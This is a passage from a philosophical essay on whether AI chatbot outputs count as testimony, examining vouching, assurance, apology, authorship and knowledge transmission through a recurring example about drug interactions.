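Sparrow and Flenady answer cases like this with Brandom's example of a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Anyone who knows how reliable the parrot is can infer that something red is there, as they could from a light sensor. But the person who draws the inference is responsible for it, and can't blame the parrot if the inference is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this with machines because somebody has usually vouched for the machine already. The parent relies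 on a manufacturer, or on a regulator that approved the thermometer. They hold that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless someone vouches for it.

Suppose, though, that someone finds an unmarked thermometer in a drawer and tests it in melting ice and boiling water. Nobody else has vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady could say that the finder now does, but vouching would then mean having evidence that the instrument works and standing by that conclusion. The evidence makes the readings a reason to believe something, and the finder would have that evidence without promising anyone anything. So the last step can be defended only in a weaker form, that a machine's output gives a person a reason to believe something if somebody has grounds for thinking the machine reliable. Reliabilists would reject even that, since they don't require anyone to have checked the process.

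The weaker claim still matters in the medicine case. The user hasn't tested the system on pairs of medicines and couldn't easily do so, so any grounds for relying on it probably come from other people, such as researchers who tested it or a doctor who recommends it. Sparrow and Flenady don't require these people to understand how the system works. It can be enough that someone whose judgment is respected by their peers has found the system reliable over time. Sparrow and Flenady add that a community may later find that it was wrong to rely on the machine, as judges may overturn earlier decisions.

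But it is hard to vouch for a system fairly. Someone may have good evidence that it is usually right about medicines without being able to check what it tells each user. Sparrow and Flenady worry that people will hold such a person responsible for claims they never made and couldn't have verified. They also note that defending a claim only by saying that the machine produced it is an excuse. A justification would include reasons to think the machine reliable.

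### A guarantee as a reason to believe

Angus Ross, Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman have defended the assurance view, which holds that a speaker who takes responsibility for a statement gives the hearer a special kind of reason to believe it. In *Getting told and being believed*, Moran (2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A detective who notices a suspect trembling treats the trembling as evidence, whether or not the suspect wanted anyone to notice. But when someone tells you something, they freely take responsibility for its truth, and Moran thinks this gives you a reason to believe it. It is a little like a promise, which you have a reason to count on because the other person has bound themselves to keep it.

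Guarantees can be worthless, because people lie and vouch for things they know nothing about. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, therefore asks why an assurance should give anyone a reason to believe, and answers that it does so because hearers trust what people tell them. Defenders of the assurance view can also say that a guarantee always gives some reason to believe, but a good one only if the speaker is honest and knows the subject. That is plausible, but it makes the hearer's belief depend on the speaker's reliability after all. Alternatively, a guarantee may be ordinary evidence, because people who put their reputation at risk tend to be careful.

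If an AI system can't give a guarantee, its user loses two things that the pharmacist's customer has. If the customer's sister asks how they know that the medicines don't mix, the customer can answer "the pharmacist told me" and leave the pharmacist to give the reasons. If the customer comes to harm, they can complain that the pharmacist let them down. A company might restore part of this by standing behind its system's answers, but the guarantee would be the company's, not the system's.

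A user who relies on a system without a guarantee doesn't necessarily lose accuracy. A pharmacist might personally guarantee every answer about drug interactions and be right 95 times in 100, while a system that comes with no guarantee is right 99 times in 100 on the same questions. If the two disagree and the user knows these figures, it would be strange to believe the pharmacist because of the guarantee. The guarantee would be a good reason to prefer the pharmacist if the user also wanted someone to answer for mistakes, or had no way of knowing the figures. Most users have no way of knowing them, so the lack of a guarantee may matter to them even if the system deserves more confidence.

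### Taking an answer back

People can withdraw what they assert and apologize if it did harm. Chatbots produce apologies constantly. Magnus and colleagues give the example of a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot apologized without any information about the mistake and asked what the topic had been.

Magnus and colleagues contrast rote apologies, such as the recorded apology for the delay that a caller hears on hold, with what Nick Smith calls categorical apologies. In a categorical apology, the person responsible acknowledges the facts, accepts blame, feels regret and undertakes not to do it again, among other things. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can manage only the rote kind. People apologize to repair relationships, and apologizing takes a moral agent who can recognize a wrong and resolve to change. If a chatbot happens to do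 better next time, the apology didn't cause the improvement.

A user can learn about two medicines by pretending that a chatbot has asserted something about the medicines, but pretending that the chatbot is sorry teaches the user nothing about the world and only adds to what the user imagines about the chatbot.

Withdrawing a claim, unlike apologizing, requires no remorse. On the commitment view, a speaker who withdraws a claim gives up the commitment to defend it, so a system that was never committed has nothing to give up. But a withdrawal also serves as a warning to hearers to stop relying on the claim, and a machine's output can do that if the machine withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones.

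Suppose a system answers 100 questions about medicines and gets 90 right, and its users, who can't tell which answers are wrong, object to all of them. If it withdraws nine of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones, a withdrawn answer has an even chance of having been right, so the withdrawal is a useful warning. If it withdraws every answer, nine in ten of the withdrawn answers are right, and users who drop one usually give up a truth. Magnus and colleagues say that chatbots are prone to apologize whenever a user expresses a grievance, even a baseless one. They suggest that better systems might refuse to apologize when they had made no mistake, and apologize more profusely for graver ones. Such apologies would be informative even if the system felt nothing.

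A withdrawal must also reach the person who relied on the answer. A pharmacist who discovers a mistake can phone the customer. A chatbot usually produces a correction only when someone asks again, and it may have no record of the earlier conversation. Its developers might fix an error about two medicines for future users while someone who already received the wrong answer still believes it.

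## Whose word it is: the developer, the training text, the system or the person who passes it on

When a pharmacist warns a customer about two medicines, the warning is the pharmacist's word. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker point out in *Authorship and ChatGPT* (2024) that readers use the idea of an author to decide whom to ask for an explanation, whose track record to follow, whom to praise or blame, how seriously to take a text, and who should pay if it does damage. A pharmacist can fill all the roles this involves. If an AI system gives the warning instead, these roles seem to be divided among the company behind the system, the people who wrote the training text, the system itself and, if someone copies the answer into a message, the sender.

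### The company

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, discusses programs that turn data into sentences, such as route planners. Google Maps could produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk and mention a roundabout near step 110. Perhaps no human had ever considered those directions, so Nickel credits their content to the computer. But Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for what it asserts or promises, so the responsibility must lie with a person, a company or nobody.

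Nickel explains how a company could be responsible by comparing the machine to a child. Bart, who doesn't know the brands or the exact price, sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholewheat flour. Lisa chooses the flour and does the talking, but anyone who wants to know why she bought it should ask Bart. She speaks on his behalf, which makes her his proxy and him her principal.

It is hard to see how a company could assert a sentence that nobody in it has seen, believes or would endorse. Green and Michel (2022) partly answer this in *What Might Machines Mean?* Someone who claimed in October 2020 that Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won had not yet asserted that he would tackle it. Once he won, they were committed to that claim, and would have been mistaken if he hadn't tackled it. A town can likewise commit itself to fining every driver who breaks the speed limit. When a camera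 records a car at 100 km/h where the limit is 80, an automatic system sends the driver a demand for 50 euros. No official has read the letter, but the demand follows from a rule that the town adopted.

A pharmacy chain could adopt a rule of warning customers about every pair of medicines that its database lists as dangerous. A chatbot that reports from the database would then speak for the chain, even about a pair that no employee has ever thought of. The developer of a general chatbot has adopted no rule that implies a warning about any particular pair. It could endorse in advance whatever the system produces, but if the system answered "no" to one user and "yes" to another who asked the same question, the company would be committed to a contradiction. Most developers instead warn users that answers may be wrong.

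Williams and Bayne object that a general chatbot usually has no clear principal. They also take up Butlin and Viebahn's dilemma about whether a chatbot is like a person reading out someone else's script or a spokesperson who chooses the words. A script reader is only a conduit, and an advanced chatbot seems to be more than that. A spokesperson makes claims about what the principal thinks, which requires the mental abilities that the proxy theory was supposed to do without. Neither description fits the medicine case well, because nobody at the company wrote the answer, and the company may have no opinion about the two medicines for a spokesperson to report.

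Some parts of a chatbot's answer are more clearly the company's word than others. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article on who holds speech rights in conversations with chatbots, accepts that chatbots constantly generate speech with which their developers would probably disagree, although developers also train them towards some content and away from other content. If a developer trains its system to end every medical answer with advice to ask a pharmacist, it is fair to call that advice the company's word, because somebody chose it. But even a deliberate choice may not always count as the company's word, since users may not take a guardrail that cuts off a sexual conversation as a message from anyone.

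Nickel holds that law and convention partly determine whose speech an automated system's output is. He imagined an airline disowning tickets that its automated system had sold at an outdated price. Air Canada later suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). There are good reasons to reject such excuses, but holding a company responsible for a sentence doesn't mean that anyone there knew it was true. Van Woudenberg and colleagues compare developers to a publisher, which is responsible for making a book possible, while the author is responsible for its claims. In their view, a chatbot's text has no author until somebody adopts it.

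### The people who wrote the training text

If anyone knows that the two medicines are dangerous together, it is the doctors and pharmacologists who studied the combination and wrote about it. The "no" on the screen might therefore be their word, passed on by the model. On this view, a model is a cultural technology that spreads what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, defend the view up to a point. The view explains how a model's sentences can get their meaning from human text even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. They argue that it fails when a model appears to refer to something in a new way, because there is no earlier human use to pass on.

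Philosophers also disagree about familiar names in a chatbot's answers. Steffen Koch has argued that such a name refers to something through a chain of communication that leads back to the people who used it in the training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that there is such a chain, but holds that the answers can still be true or false.

Even if meaning does pass through the model, training can lose much of what makes testimony useful. Suppose that, for two other medicines, a doctor reports in 2004 that one patient bled after taking both. Fifty websites repeat the warning without mentioning the report. In 2015, a trial with 400 patients finds no extra bleeding. Someone with all 52 documents could work out that the fifty warnings go back to a single patient, and that the trial is later and much larger. Training combines the documents into one set of adjusted values, in which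 the fifty repetitions may well outweigh the trial. The resulting answer doesn't show who saw the patient, how good the evidence was, or what researchers found later.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* describes the same problem among people. In its example, David wants to shun Alice because Bob calls her a cheat and Carol calls her a liar. If Bob and Carol are both relying on what Eve told them, David has only one witness, though he thinks he has two. The post criticizes the way unsourced claims like these pass for a consensus.

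*Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training will preserve general patterns in what people write better than particulars, such as who the source was, an exact quotation or a known reason for doubt. This would explain how a model can be competent on a well-documented subject and still invent a reference for its answer. The general patterns can also be unreliable, because propaganda can leave as lasting a trace as careful measurement. Search can restore some of what training loses. If the system links to a leaflet, for example, the user can treat the leaflet's publisher as the testifier.

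Much like Robin Hill, van Woudenberg and colleagues suggest reading an answer from ChatGPT as a report of what people who write online about the topic tend to say. Because those people include liars and ideologues as well as experts, van Woudenberg and colleagues think it gullible to believe the answer without independent evidence that the system is reliable on the topic, though they accept that tests can provide such evidence. But suppose a myth about two medicines is popular online. A system whose developers rewarded it for matching physicians' answers may contradict most of the people who have written about those medicines, and it would be odd to call its answer their word.

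### The system, and which system

One strong reason to attribute the sentence to the system is that the system produced it. Perhaps nobody at the company and none of the writers of the training text ever considered this pair of medicines. Apart from doubts about whether a machine can assert anything, this attribution is difficult because "the system" can mean several things.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, reviews the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers for what users talk to. One is the model, the set of trained values that may run in many copies at once. Another is a hardware instance, a copy running on particular machines. A virtual instance is a running copy that need not stay on one machine, and a thread is the series of instances that carry on one conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues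 that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, and that it has "quasi-beliefs". The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to a website's shopping cart, which is real and lasts from one click to the next although no single machine holds it.

Jonathan Birch draws the opposite conclusion from distributed processing. Because several models may take part in one conversation, he thinks that no lasting mind corresponds to the character users seem to meet, and that users project this character onto the text. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the possibility that such characters have minds.

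A conversation is hard to attribute to a single speaker if the model changes partway through. The new model receives the words so far, but not the internal states behind them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the example of a model that has begun a line of verse and is planning to use the word "rabbit" when the switch happens. The second model gets the unfinished line without the plan. The article concludes that such a conversation hosts successive minds. The switch matters even to readers who doubt that any minds are involved, because if the user asks why the two medicines are unsafe together, the explanation may come from a model that had no part in the original answer.

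In deciding whether to believe an AI output, the most useful speaker to consider is the one with a track record. A conversation is usually too short to have much of one. The character may keep its name and manner after the company replaces the underlying model, so its earlier record may no longer apply. The model's record alone isn't enough either, because the model may do much better with a drug database than without one. A record therefore belongs to a particular version of the product with particular tools and settings. Researchers can test that combination, although it is an odd thing to call a speaker.

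### The person who passes it on

Suppose the user's brother consulted the system and sent the user its answer under his own name. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* objects to this because readers want access to the thinking behind a text, and to someone who can answer questions about it. The post argues that a sender who hasn't investigated something surprising in the text doesn't know enough to share it, and that one who has could write something better. It adds that AI text would not be the sender's testimony even if AI systems turned out to have minds.

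Van Woudenberg and colleagues think a sender can make the text their own. If a snail leaves a trail on the beach that reads "I love you", nobody has declared their love until your partner writes "Really! —Elizabeth" beside it. In the same way, a printed card that reads "You're awesome!" can encourage you once a friend has signed it.

These examples are so persuasive because Elizabeth knows whether she loves you. The brother, however, doesn't know whether two medicines are safe together. Signing the message makes him answerable for the warning but gives him no grounds for it. His signature may even mislead the user, who could reasonably assume he had asked a doctor.

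How much a text's origin matters depends on the kind of text. One reply to the forum post imagines two other posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one leads to 1 from any positive whole number. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' stories, supposedly gathered in nursing homes. If both turn out to be AI output, the number is as valuable as before, because anyone can check it, but the stories are worthless. A warning about medicines falls between them. A pharmacist could check it whatever its origin, but the user can't easily do so and has to rely on where it came from.

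A single text can also contain both kinds of material. The commenter worried about first-person memories in a forum post written with an AI system's help, then found them word for word in the author's own draft. Another commenter points out that a human ghostwriter who expands a rough draft raises nearly the same problem. Ghostwriters cost far more, so people seldom had to worry about it.

What the sender did with the answer can matter as much as the system's accuracy. Suppose the system gets 90 out of 100 questions about medicines right. If the brother forwards every answer, 90% of his messages are right. If he first looks each one up, discards eight of the ten wrong answers and keeps all the right ones, about 98% of the 92 answers he forwards are right, though the messages might look the same in both cases.

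If he wrote "I asked an AI, and it answered no", he would be testifying only to what the system produced, which he does know. The user would still need to see his question, since he might have asked about a different dose. The forum post asks people to share their prompts for a related reason, to show what the sender was thinking. One reply objects that a prompt may not be enough when the output depended on a long exchange.

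### What the user needs to find out

If the warning is the company's word, the user should ask what the company gains from it. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a navigation system to send drivers past its shops. A company that sells one of the two medicines might have a similar reason to play down a danger. A developer afraid of lawsuits might train its system to warn against almost every combination. A warning from that system would then be weak evidence of danger, and the user would have more reason to believe it when it says a combination is safe.

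If the warning comes from the training text, its reliability depends on how much people have written about these medicines, how well they knew the subject and how recently they wrote. A warning about two common medicines that doctors have prescribed for decades is more likely to be right than a warning about one that came out last year. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* also distinguishes medical questions that existing records can answer from those that require a current observation or measurement of the patient. The records may well cover whether two medicines interact, but not how well this user's kidneys are working today.

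Test results for the system can make it less important to ask about the company's incentives and the system's sources. If researchers have tested the same version on similar pairs of medicines, any harm done by bad incentives or bad sources should show up as wrong answers. The user has to think about incentives and sources again in cases the tests don't cover, for instance when the medicine is new or the company has changed the model. No test of the system covers the brother, who may have shortened the answer, asked the wrong question or checked the leaflet, so the user has to ask him what he did.

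## Can a source give knowledge that it does not have?

A customer whose pharmacist warns that two medicines are dangerous together can come to know that they are, and the obvious explanation is that the pharmacist already knew. The user in the medicine case believes the same thing because an AI system said so, but the system may know nothing. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare learning from an ignorant speaker to letting someone pay your bar tab when they have no more money than you. If the comparison is right, the user has a true and perhaps reasonable belief, but not knowledge.

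### The transmission and first-link principles

Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, a paper in the journal Social Epistemology, discusses an exact version of this idea, which philosophers often call the transmission principle:

- If a hearer believes that *p* solely because a source testified that *p*, and the hearer knows that *p*, then the source knows that *p*.

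The word "solely" matters because a customer who has also read the leaflet has another way of knowing. In *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, Yu (2026) points out that one genuine exception would refute the principle, however often speakers know what they say. Yu also explains why the principle is attractive. Being right by luck is not knowledge, so if the speaker knows, the hearer's belief comes from someone who was not right merely by luck.

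A weaker principle requires knowledge only at the start:

- If a hearer knows that *p* solely through a chain of testimony, then the first link in the chain knows that *p*.

Some versions add that the first speaker must know it other than by testimony, such as by having seen it. Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, makes this plausible by imagining a country where everyone is blind and people tell each other everything they know. However long they talk, they will never find out that ripe bananas are yellow.

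The principles differ on whether a messenger can give knowledge by testimony without having it. In an example from *On Testimony and Transmission* (Carter and Nickel 2014), Rupert has lost his voice, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the internet provider and relays its instructions for fixing the router. Ian doesn't understand them, but Rupert learns what to do. The first-link principle allows this because someone at the provider knows how to fix the router. A defender of the transmission principle has to say that Ian isn't testifying at all and is more like an answering machine.

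### Whether AI systems know anything

If AI systems know nothing, the transmission principle implies that nobody gains knowledge from them by testimony alone. *The Polite Liar* (2025) accepts that they don't know things as humans do, because they have no beliefs, though their outputs still function as claims to knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that they can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which depends on the structure of a system's internal states and how those states cause its outputs. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with a kind of "animal knowledge", meaning that they can reliably pass on well-founded information but have no access to the reasons that support it.

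These weaker kinds of knowledge would help the user only if they covered this particular answer. A model might have tacit knowledge of how the liver breaks down common drugs and still be guessing about these two. They also may not be the kind of knowledge the transmission principle requires, since philosophers usually suppose that knowing something involves believing it. But the principle may be false, in which case a user could learn from a system that knows nothing.

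### Teachers who don't believe what they teach

Jennifer Lackey gives the best-known counterexample to the transmission principle. Stella is a creationist who teaches nine-year-olds. She admits that her belief rests on faith and that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it, but she thinks teachers have a duty to present what the evidence supports. She prepares her lesson carefully from reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and seem to gain knowledge that Stella lacks, since she doesn't believe what she told them. Lackey concludes that a hearer's knowledge depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, not on what the speaker believes or knows.

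Robert Audi objects with a dilemma, which Carter and Nickel discuss. If Stella would teach whatever her school required, true or false, then children who rely only on her word are right by luck. If they also know that the school teaches only truths, they have knowledge, but not from her word alone. Carter and Nickel answer that, by this standard, hardly anything that pupils learn in a classroom would count as knowledge from testimony. The dilemma also doesn't fit Lackey's Stella very well, since she follows the evidence and would presumably have taught something else if it had been different. Audi's worry is more serious for an AI system that would have repeated a popular myth about two medicines just as readily as the truth.

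In another of Lackey's cases, the speaker believes what she says. A surgeon falsely tells Millicent that her eyesight is unreliable. She has good reason to believe this, but she goes on trusting her eyes. She sees a badger and tells her friend Bradley, who has heard nothing about the surgeon. Millicent has a defeater that prevents her from knowing about the badger. Bradley doesn't have it, so he seems to know. Yu considers this a clearer challenge to the transmission principle than Stella's case, because only the speaker has the defeater and the hearer believes her in the ordinary way.

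A hearer may also fail to gain knowledge from a speaker who has it. Jill saw an orca and tells Phil so, but she would have said it anyway to promote a whale-watching business. Lackey thinks that Phil, who believes her, doesn't gain knowledge. If Lackey is right about Phil, and Stella's pupils can learn something that Stella herself doesn't know, the two cases support Lackey's view that hearers need reliable statements. On this view, a customer also wouldn't gain knowledge from a pharmacist who knows that two medicines are safe together but would call them safe in any case to sell both.

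### Knowledge from a false premise

The transmission principle has a counterpart for reasoning, which holds that nobody can come to know a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise they don't know. Ted Warfield's watch case is a counterexample. Someone has a meeting at 7 p.m. and looks at an expensive watch they trust completely. They reason that it is exactly 2:58, so they aren't late. It is actually 2:57. Their premise is false, so they can't know it, but surely they know that they aren't late.

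Baggio adapts a comparable case from Keith Lehrer. You see your classmate Nogot drive a Ford and park it in his garage, and he tells you it is his. You conclude that someone in your class owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one, but another classmate, Havit, does, though you don't know what car he has. Your conclusion is true, and you inferred it sensibly from a false premise, as the person with the watch did. Yet you don't know that someone in your class owns a Ford.

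Baggio explains the difference by asking what would happen if you learned that the premise was false. The watch owner could fall back on the true belief that it is about 2:58, which the same glance at the watch supports and which still implies that they aren't late. But if you learned that Nogot doesn't own a Ford, you would have no reason left to think that anyone in the class does.

One could reply that the watch owner was relying on the approximate time, so the knowledge never came from a falsehood. Baggio thinks this odd, because it implies that an owner reasons differently when the watch is a minute off. But perhaps people rely on the approximate time even when their watches are exactly right. The question about fallbacks is still a good way to tell the two cases apart.

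People can sometimes gain knowledge by inference from an AI system's false explanation. Suppose a system says that one medicine triples the amount of another in the blood, and the user infers that taking both is dangerous. If the medicine only doubles the amount, but doubling is also dangerous, the user may still know that taking both is dangerous. But suppose the system attributes the danger to an ingredient that neither medicine contains, and the combination is dangerous for an unrelated reason. The user then has a true belief but not knowledge, like someone who correctly concludes that a colleague owns a Ford, but only because they falsely believe that Nogot owns one.

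### Baggio's argument about AI

Baggio applies the idea behind Stella's case to machines, using Federica Malfatti's example of another teacher, Lilith. Lilith denies that people cause global warming, but she thinks she has a duty to teach the scientific consensus. She reads the right sources and explains to her students how greenhouse gases heat the planet. Baggio then imagines a medical system, HealthBot-X. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years that no doctor can explain. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history, and the system suggests a rare disorder called stiff-person syndrome and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors come to believe the diagnosis on the basis of the system's output, and the test confirms it.

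According to Baggio, in all three cases a source without the relevant beliefs conveys information reliably, and the people who receive it gain knowledge or understanding. On this view, a source's competence to testify depends on how well it performs its role in a system of reliable practices, not on what it believes. Baggio concludes that AI systems can give people knowledge and understanding that the systems themselves lack.

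The teachers and the machine are only partly similar. Stella knows a good deal that bears on her lesson, including that the evidence supports evolution, and this helps explain why her statements are reliable. HealthBot-X's reliability needs another explanation, such as good training data or a record of correct diagnoses. Tom's doctors are also a doubtful example of people who rely solely on a source, because they reviewed the system's considerations carefully and had the test result before they treated him.

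Baggio replies that the doctors wouldn't have thought to order the test without the system, and that the system's output could have given them some understanding of Tom's condition before the test result deepened it. This shows that the system was useful, but a stranger's wild guess might also have led them to the right test. Whether the doctors knew the diagnosis before the result came back depends on how reliable the system was.

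One might also object that HealthBot-X doesn't testify, because nobody can hold it to any norms. Baggio replies that people can judge how well something does its job without holding it responsible. Doctors judge whether a heart pumps blood reliably, although a heart follows no rules and deserves no blame. A diagnostic system can likewise be good or bad at producing accurate information. This is also true of a thermometer, so the reply doesn't show that the system testifies in a way that a thermometer doesn't.

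### Understanding

Lilith's students seem to gain not only facts but an understanding of why the planet is warming. Baggio therefore considers a further principle, that a hearer can gain understanding of something from a source's testimony only if the source understands it. Lilith is a counterexample only if she doesn't understand global warming, which is debatable, since she can explain the theory well. Following Malfatti, Baggio answers that Lilith understands the theory but not the warming, because to understand the warming she would have to make the theory part of her own view of the world.

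On this account, a current AI system doesn't understand what it explains, because it has no point of view of its own into which the explanation could fit. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, compares language models with three theories of understanding and also concludes that they understand nothing. But the account makes it less surprising that people can gain understanding from such systems. Baggio points out that someone can believe a reliable program's explanation while barely following it, which isn't yet understanding. The user has to see how the parts fit together, and a source can't do that for them. Plenty of people have come to understand chemistry by working through a textbook, which itself understands nothing.

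### What a defender of transmission can say

Graham and Bachman describe several ways to defend the transmission principle. One is to say that the children use Stella's words only as a sign, as people use an animal's behaviour to predict rain without assuming that the animal must know rain is coming. But suppose the same children had a teacher who believed in evolution and gave an identical lesson. They would think the same things, so it is strange to say that they would take that teacher's word but not Stella's. The defence is more plausible for AI, since many users know they are dealing with a machine and may rely on it only because it has usually been right.

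A more stubborn defender can define "testimonial knowledge" as knowledge that someone passes on. The children then have knowledge, but not testimonial knowledge. This protects the principle but makes it much less interesting, since users could still gain knowledge from AI systems that have none.

Elizabeth Fricker and Paul Faulkner argue that anyone who takes a speaker's word also believes that the speaker knows, and that knowledge can't depend on a false belief. On this view, Stella's pupils don't gain knowledge, because they falsely believe that she knows. The watch case counts against this argument, but the Ford case suggests that it is sometimes right. Suppose the user in the medicine case believes the warning because they think the system knows about medicines, and then learns that it knows nothing. If they also have evidence that it usually gets such questions right, they can still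 rely on that evidence, as the watch owner can still rely on the approximate time. If it only sounded knowledgeable, they have no reason left to believe the warning.

Others weaken the principle and require only that the speaker be in a position to know. Stella meets this condition because she has all the evidence and lacks only the belief. The weaker principle accounts for human teachers more easily than for machines, since something that can't believe anything hardly seems to be in a position to know.

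### When nobody knew first

Stella's case is consistent with the first-link principle, as Graham argues in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?* (2006). Biologists know that humans evolved, and their knowledge reaches the children through Stella, who does not have it herself. The warning about the two medicines may likewise come from doctors who know that the combination is dangerous, if the system's answer depends on what those doctors wrote.

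Carter and Nickel therefore invented a case in which nobody in the chain knows. Three religious physicists set out to show that a certain particle can't be found, because finding it would count against a tenet of their faith. One of them observes the particle. The other two repeat the experiment, get the same result and recommend the paper for publication, but none of the three believes the result. When Stella teaches it to an older class, her students seem to know something that neither she nor any of the physicists knows. Tyler Burge replies to cases like this that the chain can have the knowledge collectively, as when no single person has mastered all of a long proof. Carter and Nickel suspect that this reply is dogmatic. An instrument that reports its readings in words can give people knowledge, and nobody insists that the instrument knows what it reports.

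AI systems make such cases less far-fetched. Baggio argues that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, started new chains of knowledge instead of passing on old ones. The physics was familiar, but in practice people couldn't have used it to work out many of the shapes. If a biologist learns a shape from AlphaFold that nobody knew before, the first-link principle seems to require that AlphaFold knew it first.

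We could say that AlphaFold knew the protein's shape. This is easier to accept if knowing requires only reliability, but then a good thermometer knows the temperature. Burge's reply could also apply, since the biologists who measured other proteins knew a great deal that went into the prediction. But none of them knew this protein's shape, and it is hard to see how their separate pieces of knowledge add up to knowledge of it without the machine.

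Often the user's checking generates the knowledge, so there is no need to say either that the machine knows or that it gives knowledge it lacks. A mathematician who confirms each step of a machine's proof knows the theorem by her own reasoning, and would know it just as well wherever the proof came from. Likewise, researchers who measure a protein's shape to check a machine's prediction know the shape from the measurement. In both cases a person is the first to know, and can then tell others in the ordinary way.

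Biologists don't measure every protein, however. A biologist may rely on an unchecked prediction because AlphaFold's earlier predictions matched the measurements. This biologist isn't relying solely on the prediction itself, so neither principle applies, and again nothing needs to have known the shape beforehand.

That leaves users who have neither checked the answer nor seen any evidence about the system. Suppose a system correctly works out that two newly approved medicines are dangerous together, though nobody has ever considered the pair. Horvath suggests replacing the first-link principle with a weaker one, that someone in the chain must have had access to a reliable source of knowledge other than testimony. If a machine can count as "someone", its calculations or a database of measurements might satisfy this principle, even if the machine knows nothing. Horvath thinks even this principle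 has exceptions, but the example is peculiar. In it, a freak cosmic event makes a perfectly reliable man remark that audible sound waves occur, and his remark is true because he makes it aloud.

On Lackey's view, the user can know about the new medicines if the system's statements about such pairs are reliable enough and the user has no reason to doubt them. But Lackey also thinks hearers need some positive reason to believe what they are told, and this user has only the answer on the screen.

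## Trust by default or trust only with reasons

Suppose the user in the medicine case has no evidence about the system and no reason to doubt it. Reductionists would call the user's belief unjustified, while anti-reductionists would call it justified, at least if the answer had come from a person. The two sides have argued about human testimony since the 18th century, and most of their arguments depend on facts about people that may not be true of machines.

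### Hume and Reid

David Hume gave the classic statement of reductionism in his essay on miracles, published in 1748. He thought people learn to rely on testimony from experience, just as they learn to expect fire to burn. As DuVall quotes him, their assurance comes from the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". He thought people should be more suspicious when witnesses contradict each other or have something to gain.

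Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that trust comes before experience. He described two natural tendencies, which he called the principles of veracity and credulity. People tend to say what they think and lie only when they have a motive, and they tend to believe what others tell them. Small children believe almost anything, and experience makes them more careful. Reid argued that if credulity came from experience, it would instead be weakest in small children and grow with age.

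This is good evidence about where trust comes from, but it doesn't show that trust is justified. To justify it, Reid needed our tendency to believe others to match their tendency to tell the truth, and he thought God had made the two match. We believe a chatbot's sentences as easily as a pharmacist's, but the chatbot needn't have any tendency to tell the truth.

### Coady's case against a global reduction

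*An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony* (Malagutti, 2023) describes a strong version of Hume's view called global reductionism. A global reductionist must set aside every belief that depends on testimony, then justify trusting people using only perception, memory and inference.

C. A. J. Coady argued against Hume that nobody can establish from experience that testimony is generally reliable. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that hardly anyone has checked the geography of the world or made the observations which show that the lights in the sky are distant bodies. If Hume's "experience" means one person's own observations, there are far too few of them to support the conclusion. If it means the experience of humanity, the argument is circular, because people know about most of that experience from testimony.

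Coady also argued that nobody could discover that testimony is generally false. In his example, explorers on Mars meet creatures whose statements never match the facts. The creatures use the same word in front of a tree, a river and an empty field, so the explorers could never learn what it means and would have no grounds for calling these noises reports. Anyone who understands a language therefore has some reason to think its speakers often tell the truth.

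This argument doesn't extend to machines, because a language model uses words whose meanings people have already fixed. A developer could train a model to answer every question about medicines wrongly, and users would still understand it. Even for people, the argument supports only the reliability of testimony in general, and doesn't show that any particular speaker is reliable about medicines.

### Burge's argument from reason

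In 1993, the philosopher Tyler Burge gave the most ambitious defence of default trust. Under his Acceptance Principle, people are entitled to believe what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that an entitlement is a right to rely on a source, which people can have even if they can't give or understand the grounds for it. A child, for example, is entitled in this sense to believe what it sees.

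Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out Burge's argument for the principle:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, unless there is reason to think otherwise.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, with the same exception.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth, with the same exception.

Burge supports the first step by arguing that stating something requires beliefs and intentions, which a being forms by using reasons. He supports the second by arguing that rational beings perceive, remember and reason reliably in normal conditions, and correct their mistakes.

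Rational beings also lie, sometimes for excellent reasons. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests, so lying conflicts with a function of the liar's own reason. Graham objects that reason might have the function of giving the reasoner the truth without having the function of giving it to other people. People choose what to say, like any other action, by weighing reasons, so someone who lies to protect a friend may be no more irrational than someone who decides to take a nap instead of a walk. This criticism of Burge's argument seems right to me, though people may still usually be sincere for other reasons.

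Burge's argument does not require the rational source to be human. Graham notes that a Martian or an "intelligent blob" would qualify, so the argument might seem to cover AI systems too.

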